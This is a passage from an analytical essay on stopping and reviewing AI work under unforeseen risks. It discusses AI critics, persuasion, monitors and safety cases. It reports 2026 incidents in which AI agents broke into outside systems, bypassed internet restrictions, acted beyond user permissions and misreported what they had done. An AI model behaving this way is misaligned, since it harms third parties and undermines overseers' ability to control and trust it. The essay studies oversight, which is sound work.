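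The surprises were also neutral in that chance decided which payment or colour came up, and nobody in the experiment gained by hiding it. An overseer has to ask why an agent did not mention the pump connection, and whether it is hiding anything else. A participant who draws an unexpected marble has no such questions to ask, so we can learn little from her reaction about how an overseer would treat an agent that had stayed silent.

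A surprise in the laboratory is also easy to recognise. Ma and Schipper's participants learned from the red message which payment had been missing from their list, and later screens showed how likely it was. In a hospital, the first sign of a surprise might be an odd reading on one pump, which staff could easily attribute to a worn battery.

Most importantly, nobody in these experiments could pay to find out what was missing before taking a risk. People discovered hidden payments by playing the lottery or when the experimenters revealed them. The experiments therefore did not test the review that makes the Modified Form of the precautionary principle worth 5.4 in the hospital case. Such a review would be easy to add to Ma and Schipper's design. Participants could pay a small fee to ask whether the list was complete, and the experimenters could see whether those who had already been surprised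 paid more often.

Until someone runs that experiment, it seems unwise to let a review depend on the overseer's sense that something might be missing. If she is like the people in Warwick, that sense fades while things go well. A hospital could instead decide in advance which kinds of migration need a review, and apply the rule even when nobody is worried.

### Criticism a reviewer can check

Ordering a review helps only if the reviewer finds the connection and the overseer acts on it. An AI could help by criticising another AI's plan. Two 2024 studies are early attempts to measure such help.

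In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained language models as critics to look for errors in computer code written by another model. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code. They also reported bugs that did not exist, which McAleese and colleagues warn could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a human and a critic caught about as many bugs as a critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

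In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the text, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help.

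Models have improved so much since then that these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Both results are encouraging because the person could check part of what the AI claimed. A programmer can read the line that supposedly contains a bug, or run the code. Khan's judges could not read the text, but they could see whether a quoted sentence was in it.

An overseer is worse off when she cannot check an AI's warning that a migration is dangerous. Suppose an AI critic costs nothing to use and warns of a hidden connection in 90% of the hospitals that have one, and in some that have none. The overseer approves the migration if the critic gives no warning. If it gives a warning she cannot check, she refuses. If she can check it, she pays an engineer 1 to trace the cables and approves if he finds nothing.

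| False alarms among safe hospitals | Refuse after every warning | Send an engineer after every warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 4.6 |

False alarms do very little harm if she can check the warnings. If she can't, a critic that warns too often removes almost all the value of the migration, and she will be tempted to ignore it. If she ignored every warning, she would again be approving all migrations, which has a value of −3.6.

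Checking does nothing about the connections that the critic misses. These cause an average loss of 1 in every cell of the table, because the overseer approves one dangerous migration in ten. Sending the engineer to every hospital, with or without a warning, is worth 5.4. With false alarms at 30%, sending him only where the critic gave a warning would make sense only if the critic caught more than 94% of the real connections. An overseer needs to know the rates of misses and false alarms, both for people who could check the criticism and for people who could not. A study of AI critics that reports only how many flaws they find, or only how often people agree with them, would not give her these rates.

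### Persuasion without understanding

An overseer may also accept a warning or a reassurance because the AI argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

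The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In a follow-up, the AI that had beaten the experts kept its advantage even after they used a coaching tool to practise against it and see what it would have said at key moments.

The researchers attribute that advantage to how much information an AI can produce quickly. After the coaching, experts matched an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

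This is a problem for anyone who hopes that an AI will make overseers aware of what they have missed. An agent that lists forty considerations in a few seconds might well include the pump connection. It might also sway the overseer by the number of considerations alone, since she has time to check only two or three. Her change of opinion would look the same whether she had learned something important or been swayed by the length of the list. Reviewers may be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who discussed contested issues in text conversations, were not trying to catch a fault and could not send an engineer to check. Still, most hospital managers would struggle to resist a world-class debater's arguments.

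One can separate informing from persuading by having the AI argue for hazards that exist in some cases and for hazards that don't in others. Suppose it convinces the overseer in 90% of the hospitals that have a hidden connection and in 80% of those that have none. Since 20% of hospitals have one, the chance that there is a connection when she is convinced is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

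Her conviction then provides almost no evidence, because the chance was already 20% before the AI said anything. If the AI convinced her in only 10% of the safe hospitals, the same calculation would give 69%. The AI is equally persuasive about real dangers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it convinces her when it is wrong.

In the persuasion experiments, limits on length and speed took away the AI's advantage over coached experts. An overseer could easily take a similar precaution by limiting an agent to a short report, with the most serious hazards first, and taking as long as she likes over each one. The persuasion result doesn't show whether such limits also help people tell good arguments from bad ones. A strict limit could also cause the report to omit the pump connection, so the agent should keep a full version for engineers to search.

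### Missing a fact and missing a concept

In all of these experiments, the participants lacked facts but had the concepts they needed. Ma and Schipper's participants did not know that the lottery could pay $0, but they knew what it meant to win nothing. People in Warwick who had not yet seen a green marble, for example, could easily imagine one. A contractor who misses a bug knows what bugs are, and Khan's judges understood the questions they were answering. The chocolate bar in Maastricht came closest to a new kind of outcome, since a participant thinking about sums of money might never have considered sweets, but she understood it completely as soon as it appeared on her screen.

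The hospital overseer's difficulty begins earlier, because she has never considered that a records system could feed dosage tables to a pump. A warning about "an undocumented dependency in the infusion subsystem" may therefore mean nothing to her. She could read the warning and still approve the migration, and a record of the review would show that the AI had disclosed the danger.

These experiments therefore can't show how well an AI's explanation would work for someone in her position. That would require participants who lack the concept at the start, and they are hard to identify because asking people whether they have thought of a pump connection gives them the idea. Researchers could instead ask participants to list everything that might go wrong before they see any help, as in the comparison of lists described earlier, and study those who don't mention such a connection.

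The researchers would also need a better test than asking participants whether they understood. After the AI had explained the danger to the pumps, the researchers could show each participant a different plan, such as replacing the software for the hospital's blood bank, and ask what she would want checked. A participant who had gained the concept would ask which other machines read data from the old system, while one who had only accepted the AI's conclusion would have little to say.

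## What AI developers did after their systems acted in unforeseen ways

In 2026, AI developers had to decide what to stop, and when to start again, after their own agents did things the developers had not anticipated. They had far more at stake than volunteers betting a few euros on an urn, who lose little by carrying on after a surprise. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and some comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many of the decisions concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

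| What the developer stopped or limited | For how long | What allowed it to resume | Closest response in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | not disclosed | new tests, training and monitoring | stop with a condition |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks | better isolation and wider monitoring | stop with a condition |
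| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | until 28 August | new safety and security requirements | burden of proof on the developer |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and some training | several weeks | training resumed in part | stop, partly lifted |
| OpenAI: advanced cyber functions of its Astra model | from launch | access widens in stages | restricted release |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | repair of a security gap and further tests | stop with a condition |
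| OpenAI: the model whose behaviour led to that 11-day pause | permanently | nothing | full stop |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | permanently | nothing, but its base model stays in use | full stop |

### Testing for failures already seen

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes went beyond what its users had permitted, in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access and concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do. The company was using historical induction of the kind Grant and Quiggin describe, because it had met surprises and expected more without claiming to know what they would be.

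Before OpenAI restored limited access, it turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks sequences of actions and can pause the work until the user reviews it. OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

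The reruns are evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI had already seen. OpenAI also observed no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is better evidence about other kinds of failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much people used the model, which OpenAI does not report.

Pausing a session also limits the damage only if it happens in time. In one case the model published a result that its users had told it to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the other contestants benefited. If the model had published patient records, an equally quick withdrawal would have come too late to keep them private.

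### Two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until it had more evidence that the model behaved as intended and that the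 safeguards worked. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figure for them. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The stop also affected safety research. In August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. A developer that shuts everything down may therefore delay the research that would have found the next problem.

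OpenAI may have had reasons besides surprise for giving up the two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted it was not merely reacting to the break-in. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber skills in its safety rules, a danger it had listed for some time.

The break-in may also have been only partly a case of unawareness. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the incident. It had not monitored every research run that used tools, because it considered other work riskier. OpenAI therefore seems to have known that an agent might attack other systems but misjudged where this was likely, although it may not have foreseen how. Better estimates might have helped OpenAI, but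 they cannot help the hospital overseer who has never thought of a pump connection. The tests are the closest thing to evidence of what would have happened under a different policy, but OpenAI ran them itself, after it knew what had gone wrong.

Under one of the August measures, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of an important security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Suppose that letting a real break-in continue would do 200 times as much harm as pausing a run. Pausing is then right whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.5%, so the teams would need to be almost certain that it was false before they let the run continue. The rule requires roughly that degree of certainty, and nobody has to estimate how much worse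 a break-in would be than a pause.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough to go ahead. The argument relied on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and on the assumption that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

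Monitoring produced an alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which led to confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allows for resolving the most serious alarms. Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience requires a system to stop whenever the overseer asks. In this case the agent could keep running without resisting, because the automatic stop failed and staff were slow to decide.

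OpenAI then permanently abandoned the model, even though its scoring had already penalised the behaviour correctly. With no faulty score to fix, OpenAI may have had no obvious way to make the same model safe. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further security tests.

This condition is less demanding than it may look, because OpenAI promised to do more testing but did not say what result would keep the models switched off. A company could have met the condition whatever the tests found, and a review is worth doing only if its result can change the decision.

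The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. If it had closed only the September gap, these weaknesses would have remained. This is the best evidence from 2026 for searching widely during a stop instead of just repairing the fault that prompted it, as the hospital overseer does when she orders a review.

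The search also had a benefit that few people would have predicted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw that attackers could exploit in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since done so.

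As with the hospital agent's review of its own plan, engineers can check any weakness the AI agents report, but they can't assume there are none just because the agents report none. OpenAI says only that its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

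Outsiders have confirmed little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it had happened, so the announcement gave outsiders no chance to question the decision beforehand. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An overseer who knew only of the best-known incidents would have underestimated how often such things happen.

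### Acting before the harm

The stops in July, August and September mostly followed actions that the developer would have wanted to prevent. OpenAI acted earlier with Astra, delaying parts of the model's development and its release after deciding on 7 August that it might have critical cyber skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

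OpenAI later confirmed the rating and released Astra with limits. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber functions, and planned to extend access to more people working on defence. This is a form of bounded deference, although it limits who may use the model as well as what the model may do. OpenAI also had the model refuse more requests and added monitoring that stops work that may be unauthorised. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

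Stopping a released model may harm people who rely on it, whereas nobody outside the company relies on a model that is still in training. Stopping a training run is therefore close to a secure rule, like the hospital's refusal to start its migration. Once a model is in use, the developer is more like the overseer who has to stop a migration halfway through. OpenAI's training pauses show that a company can manage the easier kind of stop, but they are much weaker evidence that it could withdraw a system that hospitals or banks used every day.

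OpenAI based part of its confidence in Astra on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Such a test can show that a developer has dealt with one kind of unexpected behaviour in the model tested, but the result does not apply to the next model.

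In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gave two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the September pause did not cover the model.

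This decision comes closest to following a precautionary default, because OpenAI had evidence of a problem and acted before the public could use the model. OpenAI also gave up relatively little, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and customers already had a similar product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company hopes to train future models from the same base, so cancelling the product did not mean abandoning its investment in that base.

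### Safety cases as permission to continue

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

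The idea resembles Grant and Quiggin's model, in which a regulator who refuses by default gives the proponent a reason to look for hazards. But in OpenAI's version, the regulator and the proponent work for the same company, which loses money whenever the regulator refuses.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes several measures that might offset this:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it.
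- A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company has a plan ready to pause every run that depends on it.

The plan for pausing suits an overseer who expects surprises, because her approval lasts only while the assumptions behind it hold. The dissent may be even more useful, because a reviewer who checks a document item by item will probably miss whatever its authors missed, while someone who has to find a gap may look beyond the document.

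The three vetoes may add less protection than they seem to. Reviewers who rely on the same document and have similar training will probably miss the same hazards, as two copies of the same AI system would.

The September incident happened even though OpenAI had a safety case for that run too. The document named the assumption that failed, so OpenAI evidently had the possibility of internet access in mind. Trying to break the assumption before the run began would have helped. The new guidelines call for this by recommending repeated attacks on the restricted environments and on every service that a model could access during training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

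A safety case can still omit a hazard that nobody thinks to test for. thezvi praises the guidelines as a list to aim for but worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern". He doesn't explain the phrase there, but the obvious concern is that a case built from a list of risks covers only those risks. He also doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

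The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This limit does not require anyone to list what an agent might do online, but it still depends on the barrier holding. OpenAI now says it should not rely on such barriers alone.

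Some critics want a stricter default. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents along the way. Heelan thinks a developer should train models this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the developer's problem. This is close to the Strong Form of the precautionary principle. thezvi accepts some expected damage if the company could easily pay for it and does, but not if the damage could be unlimited. An overseer who suspects that her list omits the worst outcome will find it hard to tell which case she faces.

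### Reasons not to stop alone

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explained that one developer might pause to put safety measures in place while others carried on. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

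This argument in effect denies that stopping is a secure rule. Refusal mostly has a value of 0 in the models, but if a developer stops, a less careful competitor may take the lead, which could be worse for everyone. The argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A competitor gains at most 11 days from an 11-day pause, and OpenAI took that risk without any agreement that others would pause too. No developer in 2026 tested whether it could stop alone for a year without a competitor taking the lead.

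Anthropic also paused some of its work after dropping the commitment. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cyber evaluations. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two positions are compatible if those safeguards sometimes require pausing part of the work. But a reader who knew only the mid-August statement would have thought Anthropic less willing to stop than it was.

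Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. This gave them reasons both to release models quickly and to look careful, so neither a pause nor a refusal to pause is clear evidence of what they believed about the risk. Anthropic later delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said it had made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

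OpenAI has since asked for rules that would reduce the disadvantage to whichever developer stops first. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that all developers should prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed level of capability. For the first level, the proof would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

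OpenAI favours setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its own internal code, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
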